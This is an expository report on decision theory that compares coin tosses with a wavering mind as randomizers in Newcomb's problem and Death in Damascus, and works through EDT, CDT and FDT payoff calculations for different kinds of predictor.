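# Coins and Brains as Sources of Randomness in Decision Theory

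## What is the question about coins and brains?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. In some of its problems, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. Authors have portrayed this predictor as an alien, a professor, an oracle and Death. The predictor can be fallible, but it must be accurate enough that a sensible agent has to consider what the forecast was.

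Two people, Anna and Ben, face the same predictor and the same two options. Anna assigns one option to each side of a fair coin, tosses it, and takes the option that comes up. Ben has no coin. He wavers until the last moment, then acts. All the evidence suggests he could have chosen either option, and both he and a friend who knew him well would have put the odds at fifty-fifty.

Writers on these problems often assume that the predictor can foresee what Ben will do, wavering included, but doubt that it can foresee Anna's coin. *How to formalize predictors*, a forum post, objects to a predictor who always calls the toss correctly, because such a predictor would have to foresee every source of randomness the agent might use, "not just your internal decision-making". In some versions of the best-known problem, the predictor even punishes Anna for tossing the coin but does not punish Ben. Neither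 Anna nor Ben could have told anyone beforehand what they were going to do, so why should a predictor, or a theory of rational choice, treat them differently?

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known of these problems, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version given in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), a participant enters a facility, where a predictor examines her. She then sees two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents. Before she deliberates, the predictor has put the million in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if he predicted two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents afterwards.

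| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal states some conditions that other versions of the problem tend to leave out. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. He is right at the same rate, R, about people who one-box and people who two-box. And nothing the participant knows about herself should change her confidence, given either act, that the prediction matches it. Neal discusses a story that breaks this last condition. The contestant is a philosophy graduate student who knows that this is all the oracle asked her about, and that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, so she isn't really facing Newcomb's problem.

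Leslie (1991) describes an earlier player like Ben, who has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and "often as randomly as I could". Each time, the opaque box contained a note from a "Professor Laplace", who had predicted the choice. Leslie stipulates the professor's success, so the story is no evidence that anyone could predict a real waverer's choices, but it does show how readily a philosopher will grant that much foresight about a wavering mind.

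### Two ways of valuing an act

Newcomb's problem became famous because it splits two theories of rational choice that agree almost everywhere else.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. She imagines learning that she has done *a*, asks how likely each state of the world then is, and weights the payoffs by those probabilities. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

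V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

The sum is over the states *s*. P(s | a) is the agent's probability for *s* conditional on her doing *a*, and u(a, s) is the value to her of doing *a* when *s* holds.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The probabilities still depend on the act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines that dependence as causal rather than merely evidential. Soares and Levinstein's version of the formula differs from the first in one place:

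U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The "do" marks an intervention. The agent supposes that she makes herself do *a* while everything that *a* does not cause stays the same. An older formula uses the probability of the conditional "if I did *a*, *s* would be the case" in the same place. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* attributes this formula to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper.

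Now suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. The EDT values are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

By EDT she should leave the $1,000 behind, and it isn't close.

According to CDT, she should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is. He has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and her choice cannot change that. If *p* is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*.

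How good does he have to be before the theories part ways? Put R in place of 0.9. One-boxing has the higher EDT value when

1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

which rearranges to 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a guesser is enough. Nozick presumed that with an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks he was wrong about what people would do, and the arithmetic gives some reason to side with Neal, since at 0.6 the EDT values are 600,000 and 401,000. The low threshold also matters for Anna. A predictor who cannot foresee a fair toss will be right about her half the time whatever he predicts, and one half is (just) on the other side of 0.5005.

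### Death in Damascus

An agent who follows CDT knows what to do in Newcomb's problem but not in the second test problem, which comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Armendt points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the same paper introduced CDT.

Soares and Levinstein's version of Death in Damascus has a small asymmetry in the payoffs. The agent is in Damascus when Death tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or she can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted where she would be and wrote that city in his appointment book, and he must go there whatever happens now. If they are in the same city, she dies. Otherwise she lives, which she values at $1,000. Death predicts her perfectly, and she knows all of this.

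| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Under EDT, she should stay and save the dollar. Death will be wherever she goes, so staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1.

CDT has trouble with this case because its advice changes with what she expects to choose. Death's destination is already written in the book and she cannot change it, so she has to use her present probabilities for where he is. But those probabilities depend on what she thinks she will do. If she is 90 per cent confident that she will stay, she is also 90 per cent confident that Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899. According to CDT, she should flee. Yet as she becomes more inclined to flee, she grows more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. Whichever city she settles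 on, she wishes she had picked the other.

Soares and Levinstein follow the philosopher James Joyce in letting her revise her opinion until the two options tie. That happens when 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1, where *p* is her probability of staying, so at p = 0.5005. (The match with the Newcomb threshold is no accident. In both problems the side payment is a thousandth of the main prize.)

This settles what she should believe about her choice, but she still has to go to one of the cities. Joyce permits either act. Soares and Levinstein suppose, for the sake of argument, that she decides with something like a "mental coin" with a bias of 0.5005. She can find no pattern in its outcomes, but Death can predict them, so she dies whichever city she goes to. In a variant they describe, a stranger offers to sell her a truly indeterministic coin, which Death can predict no better than chance.

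Death can foresee how the coin in the head will land, but not the one in the hand. Soares and Levinstein call the foreseeable coin "pseudo-random" and contrast it with an "indeterministic" one. Their stipulations are about determinism and what Death knows, though a reader could easily think that the coin's location made the difference.

### Pure and mixed strategies

In game theory, a pure strategy is a choice of one definite act, and a mixed strategy is a choice of the probabilities with which the agent will perform each act. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, pictures an agent with a drawer full of coins of every known bias, who may pick any one of them and use the toss to choose her act. Anna is using a mixed strategy, and the coin she has picked is the fair one.

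The definition doesn't require a coin. For Zollman, the essential feature is that the agent chooses to be less certain about her own act than she could have been, so she might also use dice or ask a confederate to choose for her. An agent who simply doesn't know yet what she will do has not adopted a mixed strategy. Zollman's example is Julie, who will order lunch tomorrow and has not begun to think about it. She is uncertain what she will order, but she hasn't chosen that uncertainty. If she were still uncertain when her deliberation ended, Zollman would say that she had adopted a mixed strategy.

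Ben doesn't fit this definition neatly. While he wavers, he resembles Julie, except that he is in the middle of deciding and she has yet to start. His fifty-fifty odds don't show whether he ever finishes deliberating while still uncertain or just stops deliberating by acting.

If an agent in an ordinary decision chooses act *a* with probability *q* and act *b* otherwise, her expected utility is *q* times the utility of *a* plus (1 − *q*) times the utility of *b*. This average cannot exceed the higher of the two utilities, so classical theory allows her to toss a coin when she is indifferent but never requires it. The argument assumes that her randomizer is uncorrelated with the state of the world, an assumption Zollman calls critical. It is harmless when she is choosing between two flights, because a coin toss is not correlated with the weather. In Newcomb's problem, however, the relevant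 state is the prediction, and whether Anna's coin is uncorrelated with it depends on whether the predictor foresaw the toss.

### Three meanings of "random"

A lot of confusion about Anna and Ben comes from the word "random", which people use for three separate properties.

One kind of randomness is objective chance. A process has it if the complete physical state of the world beforehand leaves more than one result open. Soares and Levinstein's coin has it because they stipulate that the coin is indeterministic. An ordinary coin may well lack it.

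Another is unpredictability, which depends on the predictor, so the same coin can be unpredictable to some predictors and not others. A commenter on *How to formalize predictors* sorts predictors by what they can see. A mind reader knows only the agent's mind, so he can't predict a coin toss. A Laplacean demon can also track the tossing hand and the air currents, so he can predict an ordinary coin but not a quantum one. A being who has already watched the whole history of the universe and is replaying it can predict both. Even objective chance therefore doesn't guarantee unpredictability, though Neal's conditions would exclude this last being from Newcomb's problem.

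The remaining property is the agent's own uncertainty. In Neal's example, a participant resolves to one-box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know what she will do until she does the sum, but no chance is involved, and anyone who knew her rule and her number could do the sum before her.

| | Objective chance? | Can a pure mind reader foresee it? | Uncertain to the agent? |
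|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum device | Yes, on an indeterministic physics | No | Yes |
| Ordinary coin | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| Phone-number rule | No | Perhaps, by simulating her thoughts | Yes, until she adds |
| Ben's wavering | In dispute | In dispute | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row, so Anna's and Ben's cases do not differ in the agent's own uncertainty. Any good reason to treat them differently must come from the other two columns or from something the table leaves out.

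### The claim

In this report, a randomizer is any process whose result settles which act the agent performs, provided the agent cannot foresee that result. An external randomizer is outside the agent's body, such as a coin, a die or a quantum device. An internal randomizer is inside the agent's head, such as neural noise or the phone-number rule. The different treatment of Anna and Ben rests on two claims, and a person could accept either without the other.

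The claim about prediction is that if a predictor can foresee an agent's act when an internal randomizer determines it, that predictor will be unable to foresee the act when the randomizer is external, just because it is external. The claim about treatment is that, even when the odds are the same, a predictor may fairly attach a worse payoff to using an external randomizer than to wavering, or a theory of rational choice may evaluate the two differently.

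We can test both with matched cases, in which Anna and Ben have the same odds, the same uncertainty about themselves and the same predictor, and we vary one thing at a time. We could replace Anna's coin with a gadget whose output the predictor can compute, or suppose that Ben's last-moment lurch depends on a truly chancy event in a neuron. Anna could also hand the decision to Zollman's confederate, a randomizer outside her body that is also a brain. If Anna and Ben still call for different treatment when chance and predictability are equal, then the boundary of the body matters in its own right. If the difference depends only on chance or the predictor's knowledge, then "coin" and "brain" were just convenient names for those.

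## What does a predictor learn when you toss a coin?

Most statements of Newcomb's problem don't specify what the predictor learns if the player tosses a coin. *How to formalize predictors* lists three possible answers, which it numbers but does not name. A distribution predictor learns the probability of each of Anna's possible acts, so if her coin is fair, he learns that she is as likely to take one box as two. A sampling predictor learns of a single act drawn at random with the same odds as Anna's, but the draw is separate from hers, so she may act differently. An outcome predictor learns how Anna's own toss will land.

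The commenter who ranked predictors by what they can see also matched them to these options. Before the toss, the mind reader is a distribution predictor. The Laplacean demon is an outcome predictor if the coin is ordinary and a sampling predictor if it is quantum. The being replaying history is always an outcome predictor. The commenter gives the mind reader an independent draw after the toss, which looks wrong, because Anna has seen the coin by then and anyone reading her mind should know what she is about to do. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the box before she tosses.

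The post favors the sampling predictor and objects that an outcome predictor, who must foresee Anna's coin as well as her thinking, has to work "too hard". A commenter joked about this objection, then asked what "too hard" meant. He found the point somewhat convincing if it meant that people can easily build agents that nobody could predict in this way, but he still wanted a theory that didn't depend on it. The objection also assumes that the predictor can already foresee the agent's thinking, which is a large assumption for someone like Ben, who lurches one way at the last moment.

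### A predictor who knows only the odds

Let *p* be the probability that Anna one-boxes. Taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first one holds, so her expected payoff is always

1,000,000 × P(full) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

where P(full) is the probability that the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. A distribution predictor knows *p*, but he still needs a rule for turning odds into a full or an empty box, and Anna's best *p* depends heavily on which rule he uses.

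These averages describe people whose odds the predictor has already learned. They show which *p* Anna should hope he found in her. According to EDT, she should also choose that *p*, because choosing it is evidence about the contents. According to CDT, she should take both boxes for certain under every rule below, because she can't influence the contents by the time she chooses.

In an endnote to his 1969 paper, which Neal cites, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. Someone who one-boxes with probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1, therefore has an expected payoff of only $1,000(1 − *p*). With a fair coin, Anna expects $500, half of what she would get by taking both boxes. A person who one-boxes 999 times in 1,000 expects $1.

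The wording of this rule matters for Ben. A commenter on *Cheating Omega*, a forum post about beating the predictor with a quantum coin, reports the endnote as applying to people who "consciously randomize". That lets Ben off, because he isn't consciously doing anything of the kind. Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), printed a later statement by Nozick that moves the rule into the description of the problem and words it differently. The predictor now withholds the million if he predicts that the player will "base your choice on some random event". Whether this catches Ben depends on what tips him one way or the other, and on whether acting on it counts as basing a choice on it. (Whether a predictor may fairly penalize randomizers at all is a separate question.)

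Suppose the predictor predicts the more likely act, and so fills the box whenever *p* exceeds 1/2. *Cheating Omega* describes a way to exploit this rule. The player makes two quantum coin flips and takes both boxes only if both come up tails, so *p* = 0.75. The predictor, called Omega in the post, cannot know how the flips will land, so his best guess is one-boxing and he fills the box. The player then gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.75 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.25, an average of $1,000,250.

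She can do better by moving *p* closer to 1/2. At *p* = 0.51 her expected payoff is $1,000,490, and at 0.501 it is $1,000,499. The limit is $1,000,500, but she never reaches it, because at exactly 1/2 the predictor leaves the box empty and her expected payoff drops to $500. She therefore has no best *p*, but only because of how the predictor breaks the tie. If he also filled the box at exactly 1/2, that would be her best choice.

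The post then considers a less accurate predictor, who forms his forecast as before but reverses it one time in a hundred. The two-flip player expects $990,250, against $990,000 for a plain one-boxer. If the predictor reverses 49.9 per cent of his forecasts, the figures are $501,250 and $501,000. The gap is $250 each time because the reversals reduce both players' expectations equally, and only the two-flip player collects an extra $1,000 a quarter of the time. In its last case, where the predictor guesses by tossing a coin, the post mistakenly puts the two-boxer's expectation at $500,500, equal to the most a randomizer can approach. The correct figure is $501,000, so the two-boxer beats every randomizer against a pure guesser.

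The two-flip strategy gains Anna $250 over one-boxing if her predictor backs the likelier act. If he can foresee the flips, he fills the box only when she will one-box, and her expectation falls to $750,250, which is $249,750 less than she would get by one-boxing for certain. More generally, if she one-boxes with a probability *p* between 1/2 and 1, she gains $1,000(1 − *p*) if he backs the likelier act and loses $999,000(1 − *p*) if he is an outcome predictor. Randomizing is therefore worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that he isn't an outcome predictor, and it gains her at most $500.

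*How to formalize predictors* has a more extreme rule, under which the predictor fills the box unless two-boxing is certain. Anna should make *p* as small as she can without making it zero. At p = 0.01 she expects $1,000,990, and at one in a million she expects a tenth of a cent less than $1,001,000. At zero she gets $1,000. No choice is best, which is one of the paper's two objections to distribution predictors. The other is that a predictor who can respond to every possible value of *p* makes the game tree, the diagram of all possible moves, unreasonably large. A commenter accepted having no best choice so long as a theory ranks the available options in the right order. That seems a fair reply. The rule is odd but not contradictory, and people choose sensibly in other cases where a slightly better option is always available.

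A commenter on *Cheating Omega* tried to close the loophole by having the predictor leave the box empty unless the player one-boxes with probability 1. This gives the same payoffs as Nozick's rule. The objection was that nobody one-boxes with probability 1, because anybody might die before choosing, so the commenter lowered the threshold to 99.95 per cent. A randomizer can then gain less than 50 cents over a one-boxer, so the loophole remains but is hardly worth using. The same objection applies to Nozick's rule if "randomizes" just means having odds other than 0 or 1. Nobody would then ever get the million, so the rule has to depend on how people choose as well as on their odds.

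Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post, describes a gentler predictor, who fills the box with probability *p*. If Anna one-boxes with probability 0.7, he gives her a 70 per cent chance of a full box. His filling of the box is independent of her toss, so four things can happen. She one-boxes and finds the million with probability p², or one-boxes and finds nothing with probability p(1 − p). She two-boxes and gets $1,001,000 with probability p(1 − p), or two-boxes and gets $1,000 with probability (1 − p)². The average is

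1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Each percentage point added to *p* raises the expected payoff by $9,990, so the player does best with *p* = 1 and gains nothing by tossing a coin. Another commenter on *Cheating Omega* got the same expected payoff by having the predictor remove a share of the money equal to the chance of two-boxing. Under that rule, the player always finds some money in the box unless she is certain to take both boxes.

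Aaronson concludes that the predictor only has to calculate the probabilities, not foresee quantum events, for the old conflict to return. Neal agrees that the rule preserves the point of the problem, since EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, but he notes that this predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half, as it is when Anna tosses a fair coin.

Here is what Anna can expect, in dollars, under the four rules for a distribution predictor:

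| When is the box full? | p = 1 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, if she randomizes | 1,000,000 | 250 | 490 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| If p exceeds 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,250 | 1,000,490 | 500 | 1,000 | None |
| Unless p = 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,250 | 1,000,490 | 1,000,500 | 1,000 | None |
| With probability p | 1,000,000 | 750,250 | 510,490 | 500,500 | 1,000 | 1 |

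The predictor knows the same thing about Anna's coin in all four rows, but the fair coin is worth anything from $500 to $1,000,500 depending on what he does with that knowledge. Any argument that a coin helps or hurts in Newcomb's problem therefore has to start with a payment rule, and much of the disagreement in the comment threads is between people who assume different rules.

### One draw, or the toss itself

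A sampling predictor needs no special rule. He draws an act with Anna's odds and uses it as his forecast. If he knows the odds, he can do this by tossing a matching coin of his own. He fills the box if he draws one-boxing and leaves it empty otherwise, so P(full) = p, as in Aaronson's rule.

An outcome predictor also fills the box with probability *p*, since he fills it exactly when Anna's toss will come up "one box". Her expectation is therefore the same:

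1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

If Anna's coin is fair, the type of predictor affects the spread of her payoffs but not their average, which is $500,500. Against a sampling predictor, she gets $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, each a quarter of the time. Against an outcome predictor, she gets $1,000 or $1,000,000, each half the time.

The averages agree because the payoff in Newcomb's problem is a sum of two parts, a million if the box is full and a thousand if she takes both boxes. The average of a sum depends only on the chance of each part, not on how often they occur together. The post's author says in a comment that the sampling and outcome versions give the same answers in Newcomb's problem and in one other puzzle he considers, which makes the choice between them look like a matter of convenience.

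In Death in Damascus it is a matter of life and death. Let *p* now be the probability that the agent stays in Damascus. If Death is a sampling predictor, she survives when she stays and he has drawn Aleppo, which has probability p(1 − p), or when she flees and he has drawn Damascus, which has the same probability. Her chance of survival is

2p(1 − p)

With a fair coin, that is one half. If Death is an outcome predictor, he is waiting wherever the coin sends her, so her chance of escaping him is 0 for every *p*. The payoff depends on whether the prediction matches the act, so replacing an outcome predictor with a sampling predictor changes the problem.

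There may also be cases in which an outcome predictor has nothing to foresee. *Cheating Omega* favours the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which both results of a quantum flip happen, in separate branches. Omega could know this with certainty and still have only one box to fill before the branches divide. One commenter proposed that Omega use quantum entanglement to tie the contents to the flips, making them correct in every branch. The author objected that the contents would then be changing after the choice, which is no longer Newcomb's problem. As the post admits, the strategy doesn't need many worlds. It works with any randomizer whose result Omega cannot foresee.

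### Several draws and Neal's simulations

*How to formalize predictors* points out that a sampling predictor who draws repeatedly learns roughly what a distribution predictor knows, but without the infinite precision that caused trouble earlier. After a thousand draws he can tell a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.5, but he can't tell a one-in-a-million chance of one-boxing from no chance at all, so a player can't exploit him by choosing ever smaller probabilities. With any fixed number of draws, P(full) varies smoothly with *p* instead of jumping, so some *p* is always best.

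Three draws with a majority rule are enough to make randomizing pay, though only just. The box is full if at least two of the three draws are one-boxing, which has probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and Anna's expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero:

6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0

so p(1 − p) = 1/6,000. The solution that gives the maximum is p = 0.999833, and the expected payoff there is $1,000,000.08. By two-boxing about once in 6,000 plays, Anna earns eight cents more than a plain one-boxer.

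To see why three draws differ from one, let *e* be her small chance of two-boxing. This gains her an average of $1,000*e* from the transparent box in either case. With one draw, the predictor sees two-boxing with probability *e*, so she loses an average of $1,000,000*e*, far more than she gains. With three draws, she loses the million only if at least two come up "both boxes". The probability of that is about 3*e*², which is far smaller than *e* when *e* is tiny. More draws let her two-box more often. With 101, the best *p* is about 0.70 and the gain about $287. As the number of draws grows, the best *p* moves towards 1/2 and the gain towards $500, the figures for a distribution predictor who backs the likelier act.

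The three-draw calculation is Neal's, and he explains the draws by simulation. He argues that a predictor could achieve very high accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of, so the simulated participant is conscious too. A person facing the boxes then can't tell whether she is the real participant or a simulation.

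If the predictor simulates the participant once, CDT recommends one-boxing, as does EDT. Taking one box costs the participant $1,000 if she is real, but if she is simulated, her choice determines whether the real participant gets $1 million. Neal assumes that she cares about the real participant's winnings in either case and gives each possibility a probability of one half, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

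Since no simulation would be perfect, Neal supposes that the predictor might run several and go with the majority. Repeating a simulation is useful only if the results can differ. They could differ here because a predictor who can't measure a brain exactly would naturally add some randomness to stand for what he doesn't know. Neal then considers participants who deliberately randomize, all with the same *p*, and supposes that each simulation gets its own random result.

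From the inside, the three-simulation case looks like this. She has a 1/4 chance of being the real participant, for whom taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, and there her choice matters only if the other two are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

−(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, the same value that maximizes the payoff from the outside. At that *p* she has no reason to regret either result of her coin. Leaning further towards either option would make the other look better, so the value is also stable. EDT and CDT agree on all this because her belief about what the other copies do depends on *p*, not on how her own toss lands.

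Neal takes the result to refute the idea, used in some arguments for one-boxing, that a real participant and her simulations are one person who necessarily chooses the same way. The eight-cent gain does show that a participant can do better if her copies sometimes disagree, but it depends on each copy getting a separate random result. If all three simulations reproduced the real participant's coin toss perfectly, they would all choose as she does. Her expected payoff would again be 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), and randomizing would only lose her money.

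Neal thinks a predictor who simulates the player might have to simulate the coin too. Her choice may depend on which memory surfaces while she deliberates, or on whether her pencil lead breaks during a calculation, so the predictor must simulate the room as well as her thoughts, "perhaps accurately simulating coins being flipped". Aaronson also tells a commenter that his predictor has to foresee any aspect of the player or her environment that might affect her choice. George Fredericks, a physicist whose letter Nozick discusses in Gardner's column, argued on similar grounds that the predictor was impossible, since he would have to know about every light signal that was going to reach the player's eyes.

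All three are problems for the idea of a predictor who can simulate everything in a person's head but nothing outside it. A person who deliberates with her eyes open keeps perceiving her surroundings, including Anna's coin. A predictor who has to ignore everything outside the head will therefore sometimes be wrong even about people who never touch a coin, though this doesn't make the coin easy to simulate.

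### Can an accurate predictor face an unpredictable coin?

Several commenters on *Cheating Omega* thought its strategy broke the rules. One of them wrote that if Omega can't predict dice, "then he isn't Omega". A more careful version of the objection is that an author can't stipulate that a predictor is 99 per cent accurate and also give the player a coin whose toss the predictor can't foresee.

For a single player, the objection is right, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose Anna one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor has no information about the toss beyond that. If he predicts one-boxing with probability *r*, the chance that he is right is

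rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

The predictor is right about Anna most often when he always predicts her likelier act, so his accuracy can't exceed max(p, 1 − p), the larger of her two probabilities. If she tosses a fair coin, the limit is 50 per cent. For the two-flip player it is 75 per cent, and the "99 per cent accurate" Omega who reverses one forecast in a hundred is right about her only 74.5 per cent of the time. His 99 per cent accuracy is for people who have settled on one act.

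Stipulating that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about this particular player therefore limits how much she can randomize. She must one-box either at least 99 per cent of the time or at most 1 per cent. If she one-boxes at least 99 per cent of the time, and the predictor always predicts her more likely choice, the most she can gain on average by randomizing is 1 per cent of $1,000, or $10. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the most she can gain is ten cents.

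The objection fails, though, when a predictor's reputation comes from his record with a whole population, as it usually does. Suppose that 2 per cent of players toss fair coins and that he is never wrong about the other 98 per cent. He is right about half of the coin-tossers, so his overall accuracy is 98 + 1 = 99 per cent. If the other players divide equally between one-boxing and two-boxing, and he splits his guesses about the coin-tossers equally, he is also right about 99 per cent of all one-boxers and 99 per cent of all two-boxers. Anna can therefore accept his record as accurate and still toss a coin that he cannot predict better than chance.

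But the 99 per cent doesn't apply to her, because she knows that she is going to toss a coin and that the predictor is right about coin-tossers only half the time. Her case meets Neal's condition (i) for a proper Newcomb problem, since the predictor is still right at the same rate, R, about one-boxers and two-boxers. But it breaks his condition (k), because knowing that she will toss a coin changes her confidence that the prediction matches her act, so that it is no longer R given either act.

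Every participant in Neal's own example plays a mixed strategy. Half one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can always tell which half a participant belongs to. He predicts one-boxing for the 0.8 group and two-boxing for the 0.2 group. He is right about 80 per cent of those who one-box and 80 per cent of those who two-box, so (i) holds with R = 0.8.

Now take a participant who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8. She can work out that the predictor expected one-boxing. If her randomizer tells her to one-box, he is certainly right, and if it tells her to two-box, he is certainly wrong. Her two conditional probabilities are 1 and 0 where (k) requires 0.8 for both. Before she knows the result, however, her probability that he is right is

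1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8

Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, (k'). Under this condition, nothing the agent knows, including her decision to randomize, should change her overall probability that the prediction is correct. His example satisfies (k').

Anna's 2 per cent case fails even this weaker test, because her overall probability is 0.5 and the record is 0.99. Neal's example passes only because everybody in it is equally hard to predict. The ceiling is 0.8 for both groups, and the predictor reaches it with each. In general, (k') can hold for someone whose randomizer the predictor can't predict only if max(p, 1 − p) is at least R. With R = 0.99, a person with an unpredictable fair coin may turn up at the facility, but she isn't facing a Newcomb problem in which the 99 per cent applies to her.

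The change from (k) to (k') also alters the choice. In the standard problem, a participant should one-box under EDT because the act is evidence about the box. Once the participant in Neal's example has settled on 0.8 and inferred that the box is full, her act gives her no further evidence about it. She would then be $1,000 better off taking both boxes, whatever result her randomizer gives, under EDT as well as CDT. The two theories now conflict over the choice of *p* instead. If she follows this reasoning and always takes both, her odds aren't really 0.8, and a predictor who can tell the groups apart would presumably have noticed.

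The reasoning about the ceiling doesn't depend on the randomizer being a coin. If the predictor can learn only that Ben is as likely to take one box as two, he will be right about Ben half the time, just as he is with Anna. If he is right about Ben 99 per cent of the time, he has found something that Ben and his friend missed when they put the odds at fifty-fifty. So a story in which he is nearly always right about waverers but no better than chance about coin-tossers also assumes that he can find out beforehand what will tip Ben but not what will tip the coin.

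## Is a coin worth paying for when Death can predict you?

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed offers a story of this kind as a counterexample to CDT. Lu retells it in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation from the London School of Economics. Death has announced that he is coming tomorrow, and the agent must either stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Travel is free this time, so the two cities are equally good. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a fair coin for her. If it lands heads she goes to Aleppo, and if it lands tails she stays. Death has already foreseen whether she will accept the offer, but he can't foresee how the coin will land because it is indeterministic. The question is whether she should pay for the toss.

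Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, let *f* be the fee, and let *c* be her credence (her degree of belief) that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, her options are worth:

Staying in Damascus: c

Going to Aleppo: 1 − c

Tossing the coin: ½c + ½(1 − c) − f = ½ − f

The values of the two cities add up to 1, so the better city is worth at least ½ and always exceeds the value of the coin by at least the fee. In Soares and Levinstein's version, survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. The coin is then worth $499 and the better city at least $500, so by CDT she should never pay for the coin.

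Under CDT, even a free coin would at best tie with choosing a city directly, and only if *c* were exactly one half. Death's inability to foresee the coin adds nothing to its value under CDT.

EDT gives the opposite answer. If she stays in Damascus, she can be sure that Death is there, so staying is worth 0. Going to Aleppo is worth 0 for the same reason. The coin is still worth ½ − f, so she should pay any fee up to half the value of her life. Soares and Levinstein agree that she should buy the coin, and they find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would turn it down.

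Death doesn't have to be perfect for this. Suppose he is right with probability *R* about people who choose a city for themselves. Each city is then worth 1 − R under EDT, and the coin is worth buying when

½ − f > 1 − R, or f < R − ½

The most she should pay for the coin is proportional to how much more often Death predicts her correctly than he would by guessing. If he is right 60 per cent of the time, the coin raises her chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent, so it is worth a tenth of the value she places on surviving. If Death can only guess what a waverer like Ben will do, a coin wouldn't improve Ben's chances, so he has no use for one.

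### Why an undecided mind looks as good as a coin

Suppose the agent wavers as Ben does and is equally likely to end up in either city. Her credence *c* is one half. Under CDT, leaving the matter to her own wavering is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, the same as the coin before the fee. But in Ahmed's story Death foresees where her wavering will take her, and he doesn't foresee the coin. Here are the probabilities, assuming that Death picks a city at random if he expects her to toss:

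| | She wavers | She tosses the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both in Damascus | ½ | ¼ |
| Both in Aleppo | ½ | ¼ |
| She is in Damascus, Death in Aleppo | 0 | ¼ |
| She is in Aleppo, Death in Damascus | 0 | ¼ |
| Her chance of survival | 0 | ½ |

In both columns, she and Death are each equally likely to be in either city. The columns differ only in how often she and Death are in the same city. The CDT calculation uses Death's overall chance of being in each city, not his chance given where she goes, because her going to a city doesn't cause him to be there.

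A defender of CDT can reply that this is no more a mistake here than in Newcomb's problem, though the position is less comfortable. In Newcomb's problem, she needn't have any opinion about what the opaque box contains, but Lu points out that she does need one about where Death is, because which city is better depends on where he goes.

### The coin under functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein use the coin to argue for a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her own decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one of them displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, provided both are working, though neither has any effect on the other. They call this kind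 of link subjunctive dependence. Soares and Levinstein's formula is the CDT formula with the intervention in a different place:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(algorithm outputs a)) × u(a, s)

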